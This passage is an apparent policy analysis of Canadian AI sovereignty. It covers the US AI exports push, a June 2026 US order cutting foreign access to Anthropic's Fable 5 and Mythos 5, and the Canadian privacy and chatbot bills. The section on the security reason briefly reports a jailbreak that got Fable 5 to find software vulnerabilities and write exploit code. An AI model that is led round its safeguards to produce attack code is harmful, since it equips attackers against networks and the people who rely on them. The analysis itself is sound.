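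The Canadian government can take part only as a customer, and it isn't the kind the program mainly seeks. The call favours markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, while Canada is mostly choosing between American suppliers and Canadian or European ones. The administration has also aimed much of its new financing at developing countries, so Canada is left with introductions to American suppliers and a list of what they offer.

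American cloud companies already dominate the Canadian market without this help. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Chavez makes a similar point about India, where American companies are already expanding. In such a market the program could slow ordinary sales and make them political. The same could happen in Canada, where being on a list promoted by the Trump administration might not help a supplier win a public contract.

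### The position in Delhi

The fullest statement of the American position is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech by the head of the White House science office, who led the US delegation to the February summit in New Delhi. Kratsios defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the good of a country's people. He said a country should start with "rapid adoption of the best components" available while its national champions develop their own.

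Kratsios contrasted this with trying to rebuild the whole stack alone and falling behind. He also rejected global governance of AI, arguing that governance should be local and fit the needs of particular people. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) read the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

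Kratsios also announced a National Champions Initiative, so that no country would have to choose between completing its stack and developing its own AI. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading companies in American packages, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The rules that followed about six weeks later were much narrower, because they required case-by-case approval and set a home-country limit.

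### The argument, step by step

Kratsios's case for American technology has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No country can build every layer of the stack.
2. The American layers are the best available.
3. A country that uses them stays in control.
4. Buying American therefore serves sovereignty.

Kratsios called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country", and hardly anyone disagrees. Even the export program calls for only 51 per cent American content in the hardware. But a country can avoid depending on one supplier without building everything itself. India is building substitutes where it can. Chavez describes how it uses American chips while funding models in Indian languages, organizing its own data, and offering subsidized compute from several providers.

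Kratsios replies that countries that wait until they have "tried and failed" to become self-sufficient will miss years of benefits, and that those that buy now can still develop their own technology. This is a good answer to a government that plans to do without foreign AI. But Canada expects American cloud companies to provide much of its computing, so the two governments already agree on using foreign technology.

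Kratsios said that American services are more capable and cost-effective than their competitors for nearly every application. He is largely right about the performance of chips and frontier models. He also said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms live outside the United States.

However, buyers have to consider whether a service will still be available next year, as well as how well it performs. Many public services don't need a frontier model, and a hospital might sensibly prefer a weaker model for summarizing patient notes if nobody can take it away.

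The United States replies that its products are also more secure. Kratsios promised supply chains that "minimize backdoor risk", the risk that a manufacturer has left a hidden way into the equipment. That is a reason to prefer American equipment to a less trustworthy rival's, but it wouldn't help a Canadian hospital if Washington lawfully ordered its supplier to stop serving it.

The United States holds that a country using American AI stays in control, and this is the premise on which the two governments mainly differ. Kratsios said of the infrastructure American companies build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." He said that local companies could adapt American and open-source models to their own languages, and that encryption would help countries keep sensitive data "within your borders and within your control".

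Chavez, writing just before the speech, called the American offer control at the "deployment layer". The customer decides how to set up the system and which rules govern its use, but the chips, the frontier models and often the cloud still come from companies that answer to the US government. Chavez found no American commitment to uninterrupted access, and no right for customers to take their systems elsewhere if US policy changed. The CLOUD Act also applies to American providers wherever they keep the data.

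The speech addressed some of these concerns. It covered data storage, which Chavez had found missing from the earlier statements, and Kratsios said the United States wasn't trying to lock customers in to one vendor. Encryption can also protect data while it's being processed. With a technique called confidential computing, a processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the cloud operator can't read. If this works as intended, an American provider would have little readable data to hand over, but it could still shut the service down.

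The April rules could have turned the promise of control into contract terms. According to Chavez, several American companies had already raised the same worries when the Commerce Department asked for advice, including foreign customers' exposure to US law and the chance that Washington would cut off access. The department nevertheless published a call with no requirements on either point. Applicants must explain who will own and operate the infrastructure, but the customer doesn't have to own it.

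Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on what the customer buys. "It's yours" is a fair description of a data centre that a Canadian company has paid for, or of a model whose weights it holds, but a poor one of a subscription. The US withdrawal of Anthropic's models from foreign users in June showed how little control a subscriber has. Chavez suggests that Washington could narrow the gap between owning and subscribing by publishing clear terms for suspending a service and giving customers a practical right to leave. Washington would lose some leverage but have a better answer for buyers who fear being cut off.

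The conclusion that buying American AI serves sovereignty holds if sovereignty means having good AI and deciding how to use it at home, but it doesn't necessarily hold if sovereignty means that another government can't use the technology to put pressure on the country. A purchase can make a country both more capable and more vulnerable, and the executive order's goal of American "dominance" gives a foreign buyer some reason to worry about becoming more vulnerable.

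American officials can reply that refusing to buy has its own drawbacks. A country with weak AI isn't very independent either, and one that turns to a Chinese supplier has only changed whom it depends on. Some governments also use sovereignty as a cover for protecting local companies from competition, as Chavez concedes. These are good reasons to buy American technology but not to rely on it alone, and a government worried about coercion could accept all of them and still pay for a domestic alternative.

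### The three Canadian cases again

By the Delhi definition, all three of the arrangements used to test Canada's definition could count as sovereign:

- **US-owned cloud with servers in Quebec:** yes, because the hospital gets leading technology and keeps its data in Canada, although it rents what Kratsios said a country should own.
- **Canadian model on Nvidia chips in a Canadian-owned data centre:** yes, and this is almost exactly what Kratsios recommended.
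- **American model in a Canadian-owned data centre:** yes, even if the American vendor keeps the weights.

The two governments agree that the Canadian model counts as sovereign. But Canada also requires that no foreign government be able to withdraw the service, which rules out the Quebec cloud, and the American model too unless the Canadian operator has its own copy. The Delhi definition has no such requirement, so a Canadian minister and an American diplomat could both praise sovereign AI while the diplomat had in mind a service that the minister wouldn't accept as sovereign.

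Carney and Kratsios would also disagree about the order of steps. Carney put buying from abroad last, whereas Kratsios would have countries buy first and build at the same time. The difference is smaller in practice because Ottawa already helps Canadian companies pay for foreign compute while it invests in Cohere.

The on-demand route may suit Canada better than the menu. A Canadian data-centre company could use it to order American chips without the rest of an American stack. The company could then run Cohere's models on those chips, an arrangement that both governments could call sovereign.

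## The June 2026 cut-off of American models

In June 2026 Canadian companies saw how quickly they could lose access to an American model. On 12 June, six weeks before Global News published its story on the embassy briefing, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and shut both models off for every customer.

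Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was on general sale, blocks most requests that could help someone attack a computer system. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend computer networks.

The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working everywhere.

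### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a section of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Canada isn't one of those countries, but the order still covered Canadians unless they were also US citizens or lawful residents.

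Anthropic probably wasn't exporting anything. A customer in Toronto sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on the supplier's servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it wrote that "potential access" to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. The department could answer that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its replies, a process called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code doesn't count as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it.

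The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, partly on these grounds. Even if it is right about the law, that would have done little to help Canadian customers in June. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, and a court case takes much longer.

### The security reason

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

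Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

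The government has published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

### How access returned

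| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Selected Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | Cleared for some US organizations | Preview for approved US customers |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Some US organizations | Preview for approved customers |
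| 9 July | Available worldwide | No announced return for foreign members | General release due |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most powerful future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. The Canadian government had no part in negotiating the terms on which Canadians regained access to Fable 5.

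In OpenAI's case, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 before it came out. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The preview was for the United States only, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

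Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default". The White House soon cleared a general release, which OpenAI planned for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

By 24 July, no announced export control on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was still in force, and Canadians could again buy Fable 5. Mythos 5 was probably still unavailable to most foreign organizations. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organizations and was still working with the government on access for the rest. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union was still seeking access to Mythos on 1 July and that Commerce could withdraw access again. On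 17 July, S&P Global described the restriction as only "partially reversed".

It was unclear how the order affected Canada's access to Mythos. On 2 June, ten days before the order, Solomon had announced that the government could use Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The access was meant to help defenders find weaknesses in government services and critical infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. It covered Mythos Preview, an earlier version that the order didn't name. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept the preview but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. BetaKit asked Anthropic and the Canadian centre whether Canadian organizations had regained access to Mythos, but had no answer to report when it covered the end of the controls in *Canadians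 can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026).

### Carney's case for a spare

Carney responded on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify", Fortune reported. This was milder than his talk of weaponised AI at the strategy's launch ten days earlier, perhaps because Canadian and American trade negotiators were about to meet at the G7 summit in France.

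The milder argument is the better one because it doesn't depend on American motives. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that Carney, a former central banker, compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis. A bank that looked sound on its own could still be in danger then because it relied on the same few institutions as its competitors. Similarly, it is sensible for one hospital to choose the best model on the market, but if every hospital chose it, they would all lose service on the same day if that model became unavailable. A technical fault or a bankruptcy could cause that as easily as an order from Washington.

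Hemmadi (2026) reported in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* that Carney's remedy was "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI that countries use for security and critical systems. This goal is narrower than sovereign AI, because a backup model doesn't have to be Canadian. A ministry that used both Anthropic and OpenAI would be diversified in the ordinary sense. But within two weeks both companies were withholding their newest models from Canadians at the US government's instruction or request, so two American suppliers are less independent of each other than they appear.

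Canadian AI companies saw an opportunity in the order, which Cohere's Aidan Gomez called a "massive wake-up call". *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Joelle Pineau, the company's chief AI officer, described a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses and many inquiries from governments outside the United States and China. Augure, another Toronto AI company, also reported a surge. Neither company gave figures, and both benefit if customers worry about American suppliers. Some of those inquiries may have come to nothing once Fable 5 returned.

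*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that others in Canada concluded instead that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. A domestic substitute can't fully meet that need while the best models are American, so Canada would have to negotiate with Washington as well as build at home.

### What the cut-off proves

The US government can cut off Canada's access to a commercial model within hours, without warning or a new law. Before June this risk was theoretical, and critics of sovereign AI could fairly call it far-fetched. Kessler made clear that the government still has this power, telling the House committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

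There is little sign that Washington was trying to punish or pressure Canada. The order covered every foreign country, made no demands of them, and ended after the supplier changed its safeguards. If the government had a particular target, it may have been Anthropic. Just Security noted speculation about this, which arose because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February.

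Commerce could have exempted allies but didn't. American export rules normally let most goods go to Canada without a licence, so an exemption would have been familiar to the officials who wrote the letter. Haste may explain the lack of one on 12 June, but it is a weaker explanation for 26 June, when the government had spent two weeks on the problem and the first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were American. OpenAI's preview followed the same pattern. This is the most worrying part of the episode for a Canadian buyer because it suggests that allies come after Americans even when officials have time to choose.

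The damage to everyday services was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before it was cut off for 19, so few organizations could have come to depend on it. A Canadian office that used an older model was unaffected. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser, said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the loss was greater in cybersecurity, where companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. According to Anthropic, no other model was as good at that work.

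Washington has not yet withdrawn a model that Canadian hospitals or banks use every day. If it did, it would use the same legal tool, but the effects would be much worse.

### A hospital loses its model

A group of Ontario hospitals might use an American model to draft discharge summaries, the notes that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and each summary might take 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at US$5 per million input tokens and US$30 per million output tokens. At those rates, 1,000 summaries a day would cost the hospitals US$50 for input and US$30 for output, or US$80 in all.

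One Friday evening the supplier withdraws the model. The hospitals' software requests it by name and gets an error message. Patient records are safe, but the software can't produce summaries. If doctors write them by hand at six minutes each, replacing the $80 service takes 100 extra hours a day, the working day of a dozen or more doctors. Over a cut-off as long as June's, that adds up to 1,900 hours.

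A fallback would avoid most of this, but the choice depends on what the hospitals want to guard against.

| Fallback | Main cost | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Testing, and perhaps weaker summaries | Washington restricts only the newest model |
| Model from a second American supplier | Testing, another contract and a privacy review | One supplier fails or has to stop |
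| Model that the hospitals hold on their own machines | Hardware and staff all year, and perhaps weaker summaries | Every American supplier has to stop |

The hospitals can't skip testing a substitute model. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised affected companies to check their validation procedures, data rules and promises to customers before switching models. If clinicians compared 500 old summaries with the substitute's versions, at ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours. That is less time than the clinicians would together spend writing summaries by hand in one day, but the hospitals would avoid that writing only if they tested the substitute before they needed it.

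The usage bill might fall, because Terra, the middle GPT-5.6 model, costs half as much as Sol, so the same work would come to $40 a day. The guide also warned that systems that automatically adopt the newest model were especially exposed. Hospitals that had stayed on a tested older version wouldn't have needed a fallback in June.

Much of Canada's sovereign AI policy would have done nothing for these hospitals in June. Storing data in Canada doesn't keep a model running, the public supercomputer is years away, and the Compute Access Fund helps companies rather than hospitals. The strategy's support for open-source models would have helped most, if the hospitals had already installed and tested one. Ottawa's later investment in Cohere could help in a future cut-off if hospitals run the company's models themselves.

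A purchasing rule would be cheaper than any of these programs. Governments could require public bodies that use AI for critical work to keep a tested substitute that no foreign government can switch off. Ottawa could impose this on federal departments, but the provinces would have to do it for hospitals. The federal bank regulator already expects banks to plan for the loss of a critical supplier.

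### Protection without a say

American officials can argue that the controls protected these same hospitals. Canadian institutions run much of the same software as American ones, so a criminal who used Mythos 5 to find a flaw could attack both. The administration wanted US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

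Canada shares the concern. On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organizations to act on the risks from frontier AI. The call followed a joint statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

This is a good argument for restricting a model with unusual attack capabilities, but a weaker one for restricting users by nationality. The order barred Canadian officials who defend government networks from using the two models, but not American criminals. It also couldn't restrict Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it.

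Allies also objected to how Washington made the decision. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Canada could make the same complaint even if it accepted every American claim about the danger. A shared process might have produced an exemption for allied cyber agencies, or at least a few days' notice for hospitals.

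Kessler told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review, and that "is informed" letters don't require formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The embassy in Ottawa is part of the State Department, so the diplomats who offered Canada more partnership in July worked for a department whose formal approval Commerce hadn't needed.

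## Trust: privacy, online harm and who answers for it

The problem in June was access to American models, but most of the AI legislation now before Canada's Parliament deals with harm from AI, such as a program turning down a loan applicant or a teenager growing too attached to a chatbot. Canadian ministers mostly have such cases in mind when they talk about trust, but the AI for All strategy uses the word more broadly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls trust the strategy's "north star" and includes in it Canadians' confidence that they will share in AI's benefits, a confidence that privacy law cannot create.

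### Why Ottawa ties trust to adoption

The government wants 60 per cent of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. The ministry agrees with Solomon that the speed of adoption will depend on trust. It cites an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on training and literacy. It adds that 34 per cent of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36 per cent think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity.

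The Melbourne researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, about 1,000 of them in Canada. The split between good and harmful matches an online poll of about 1,500 Canadians that the firm Leger ran in August 2025. Online panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, so both surveys probably missed some of the Canadians who avoid technology most. People in emerging economies reported more trust than people in rich ones, so Canada's low place in the international ranking is partly due to its being a rich country.

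Canadians are clearly wary of AI, though it is less clear that this limits adoption. The ministry names low trust and low literacy as the "binding constraints", but by its own figures Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 per cent, so many Canadians seem to use a technology they don't much trust. Business use is weaker, and a small manufacturer may hold back because of the cost or because nobody on staff knows how to set the system up.

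### From one AI law to two narrower bills

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and it lapsed in January 2025. The act would have required companies with "high-impact" systems to assess the risks, keep records and publish descriptions of the systems, according to DLA Piper (2026). Another law firm, WeirFoulds, adds that the act would have required them to reduce bias, and that it provided for ministerial orders and AI-specific offences. Critics complained that it left the meaning of "high-impact" largely to later regulations. A House committee was still reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause when Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*.

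Solomon didn't revive it. In a speech a few weeks after taking office, he said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He still wanted rules that protected people's data and privacy, and the two bills of June 2026 fit that description fairly well. Bill C-36 covers personal data and Bill C-34 covers social media and chatbots, but neither regulates AI in general. A company that sells AI for inspecting bridges would have few new duties under either bill, even though a bad inspection could kill people.

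### Bill C-36 and personal data

Bill C-36 would replace the main part of the federal privacy law for businesses, which dates from the start of the century. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts it as the third attempt to do so in six years. The bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, and it is the only one of the two bills with general rules on AI decisions.

Suppose a bank refuses a customer a mortgage because its software scores her as a bad risk. If she asked, the bank would have to explain what type of personal information the software used, where it came from, and which factors mattered most. She could then put her case in writing to an employee who could review the decision, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The rule covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so the bank couldn't avoid it by having someone sign off on the software's result. But the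 employee wouldn't have to change the result, and the rule would apply only where the effect on her could be legal or "similarly significant", a higher bar than the one in Bill C-27. Quebec has had a similar rule since 2023.

The bill treats anyone under 18 as a child and all of a child's personal information as sensitive. That affects how closely a company must guard the information, how long it may keep the information, and what kind of consent it needs. A company that runs a homework chatbot would have to take extra care even with a 17-year-old's ordinary account details.

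Other parts of the bill give companies more freedom. A company could collect, use or disclose personal information without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the foreseeable harm to the person and a reasonable person would expect the company to do so. Bill C-27 didn't extend this exception to disclosure. The company would have to document its assessment of the privacy risks first, and it couldn't use the exception to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG infers that targeted advertising and personalized prices would need express consent.

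The rule on sending data abroad bears most directly on sovereign AI. A Toronto insurer would have to assess and reduce the privacy risks, for instance through its contract with the supplier, before sending claims to an American model. A contract can stop the supplier from selling the claims or training a model on them, but it can't override a CLOUD Act order.

The regulator could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly defying an order, a court could impose a fine of up to $25 million or 5 per cent. A company with $20 billion in global revenue could therefore face a penalty of up to $600 million, or a fine of up to $1 billion for the worst offences. People could also sue for damages within two years of a finding that the company had broken the law.

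The regulator would be a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with five full-time members. One of them, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints and propose penalties. A company that disagreed could ask the Commission for a review and then appeal to the Federal Court. All these officials would have to consider economic growth, innovation and Canada's trade obligations as well as privacy when using their powers. An American company facing a large penalty would have good reason to cite the trade obligations.

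This arrangement would take oversight of business privacy away from the federal Privacy Commissioner. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, considers that unnecessarily risky, according to Law Bytes' *Episode 275*. The existing office has 25 years of experience with the current law, and the new one has no staff. In the arrangement's favour, a single chatbot conversation can raise both privacy and safety questions, and Bill C-27 would have split the work among three bodies, as DLA Piper points out.

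Bill C-36 has moved slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* shows no debate on it before the summer break, and Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, said its outcome depended on the fall session. Even if it had moved quickly since then, it could not have been in operation by December, because its regulator can't exist until Parliament passes Bill C-34. Parliament Audit (2026), in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, expects the new privacy law to take effect in about 2030.

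### Why Ottawa summoned OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. The company confirmed it had banned the account in June 2025. Employees had discussed going to the police, but OpenAI decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others, which was its threshold for a report.

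Solomon summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa to explain how the company decides when to call the police. They met him and other ministers on 24 February. He said afterwards that he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days OpenAI promised to use a more flexible threshold for calling the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and get better at catching banned users who return. It disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, and said that under its new rules it would have reported the first one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town.

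The summons was political pressure. Solomon had no legal power to make the executives come, and he couldn't enforce the promises they made afterwards. Canada has no chatbot law that would stop OpenAI from going back to its old threshold.

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would be the first. When culture minister Marc Miller introduced it on 10 June, the Government of Canada (2026) acknowledged that "very little" in current law requires online services to prevent harm.

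A chatbot company would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot produces seven kinds of harmful content, including material that incites violence or leads a child to self-harm. It would also have to reduce the risk of the chatbot posing as a human, giving advice a user could reasonably rely on while posing as a doctor or lawyer, encouraging suicide or serious injury, or manipulating the user into an emotional attachment that leads them to "withdraw socially or disconnect from reality" (Torys, 2026).

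If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the emergency rule requires the service to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediate help from a human being, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. To do this, a company has to check conversations for signs of danger. The bill exempts private messages between people to protect privacy, but many users would consider what they tell a chatbot at least as private.

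In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Ridder (2026) reported qualified support for the chatbot rules. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said much would depend on how the details were worked out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to do more about sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot could repeatedly agree with a user's grievance without matching anything on the bill's list.

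Members of Parliament have argued much more about social media. The bill would bar children under 16 from holding accounts on some services until the regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, exempts those services as safe. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the ban would come first and any exemptions later, with no criteria or timetable for granting them. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. In the meantime, adults would have to prove their age too. Account history would be enough for most, but those who look close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The law is meant to increase trust, but some Canadians would first have to give more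 personal data to companies they distrust.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary sensibly proposed delaying the ban until the Commission can judge the companies' safety plans. The civil liberties group OpenMedia asked MPs to rethink the age checks and make the Commission more independent (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Miller has said he is open to amendments, and Collins (2026) reported in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* that he is interested in covering games as well.

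On 5 December 2026 the bill was still in the House heritage committee. One day of public testimony remained, and MPs were to take up amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the government can probably pass the bill in whatever form it chooses before it goes to the Senate. Solomon promised in September that the regulator would have "teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

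### The American position

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws covering particular kinds of data, such as medical and financial records, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. About 20 states have broad privacy laws, so Americans' rights depend heavily on where they live.

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December the president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to override them. The order couldn't repeal any state law by itself, and it exempted child-safety laws from the proposed override.

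Protecting children is the major exception to American reluctance to regulate. A 1998 federal law requires websites and apps aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, after the person in it reports that it was published without consent. Bill C-34 has nearly the same rule, but with a 24-hour limit. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

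Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least US$1,000. New York has a similar law on suicide and self-harm.

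The US government's published complaints about Canadian digital law have mostly concerned money. Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, and Ottawa dropped the tax within days. The US trade representative later objected to the Online Streaming Act, which lets the regulator require streaming services to help fund Canadian programs, and to the Online News Act, under which large platforms pay news publishers. None of these measures deals with privacy or chatbots. But in August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose "digital services legislation" discriminates against American companies, and Bill C-34 could fit that description.

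Ottawa responds that the bill would treat all services alike wherever they are based. The wording does this, although most of the companies large enough to be affected are American. The government has also made a concession on another issue. In the same two weeks of June when it introduced the two bills, it moved to block new rules requiring streamers to fund Canadian content, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026).

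### A chatbot learns that a user may hurt someone

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several evenings that he intends to hurt a former classmate, and asks it about weapons. The chatbot company's filter flags the conversations, and an employee reads them.

Canada's current privacy law allows a company to tell the police about a user without the user's consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but doesn't require it to. American federal law similarly allows a company that stores people's messages to give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that there is an urgent danger of death or serious injury. In California and many other states, a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have a duty to protect the intended victim. That duty comes from the relationship between therapist and patient, and a court would be unlikely to find such a relationship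 between a chatbot company and its user.

| | Canada today | United States today | Canada under Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company interrupt the conversation? | No | No federal rule | Yes |
| Must it direct the man to help? | No | Some states require this for suicide and self-harm | Yes |
| Must it tell the police? | No, but it may | No general federal duty, but it may | The Commission would issue guidelines |
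| Who can hold it to account? | The courts, if someone sues | The courts, and state or federal consumer agencies | The courts and the Commission |

The bill would change least on reporting users to the police, the issue that mattered most at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had already ended the shooter's conversations by banning the account, but it didn't call the police. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill in committee, but according to the government's summary, the Commission would only issue guidelines on when a service "should notify the RCMP", the federal police. Guidelines usually aren't binding, but they would still help, because a company that ignored them would find it hard to argue that it had acted responsibly, and employees like those at OpenAI could point to an outside standard.

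Bill C-36 gives the company a reason not to report people too readily, because a report discloses very sensitive information about them, and the man in this case might be writing a novel.

### Who should set the threshold

The risk of false alerts is a good reason to stop short of a strict duty to report. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users produces about 10,000 false alerts. Human reviewers can remove many of these. But if the law punishes a company for missing a real threat and never for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist, its reviewers will pass on anything doubtful. The police would then have to search thousands of reports to find the few real threats, and people with frightening thoughts would learn not to mention them to a chatbot that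 might have steered them to help. A determined user could also avoid detection by running a model on their own computer.

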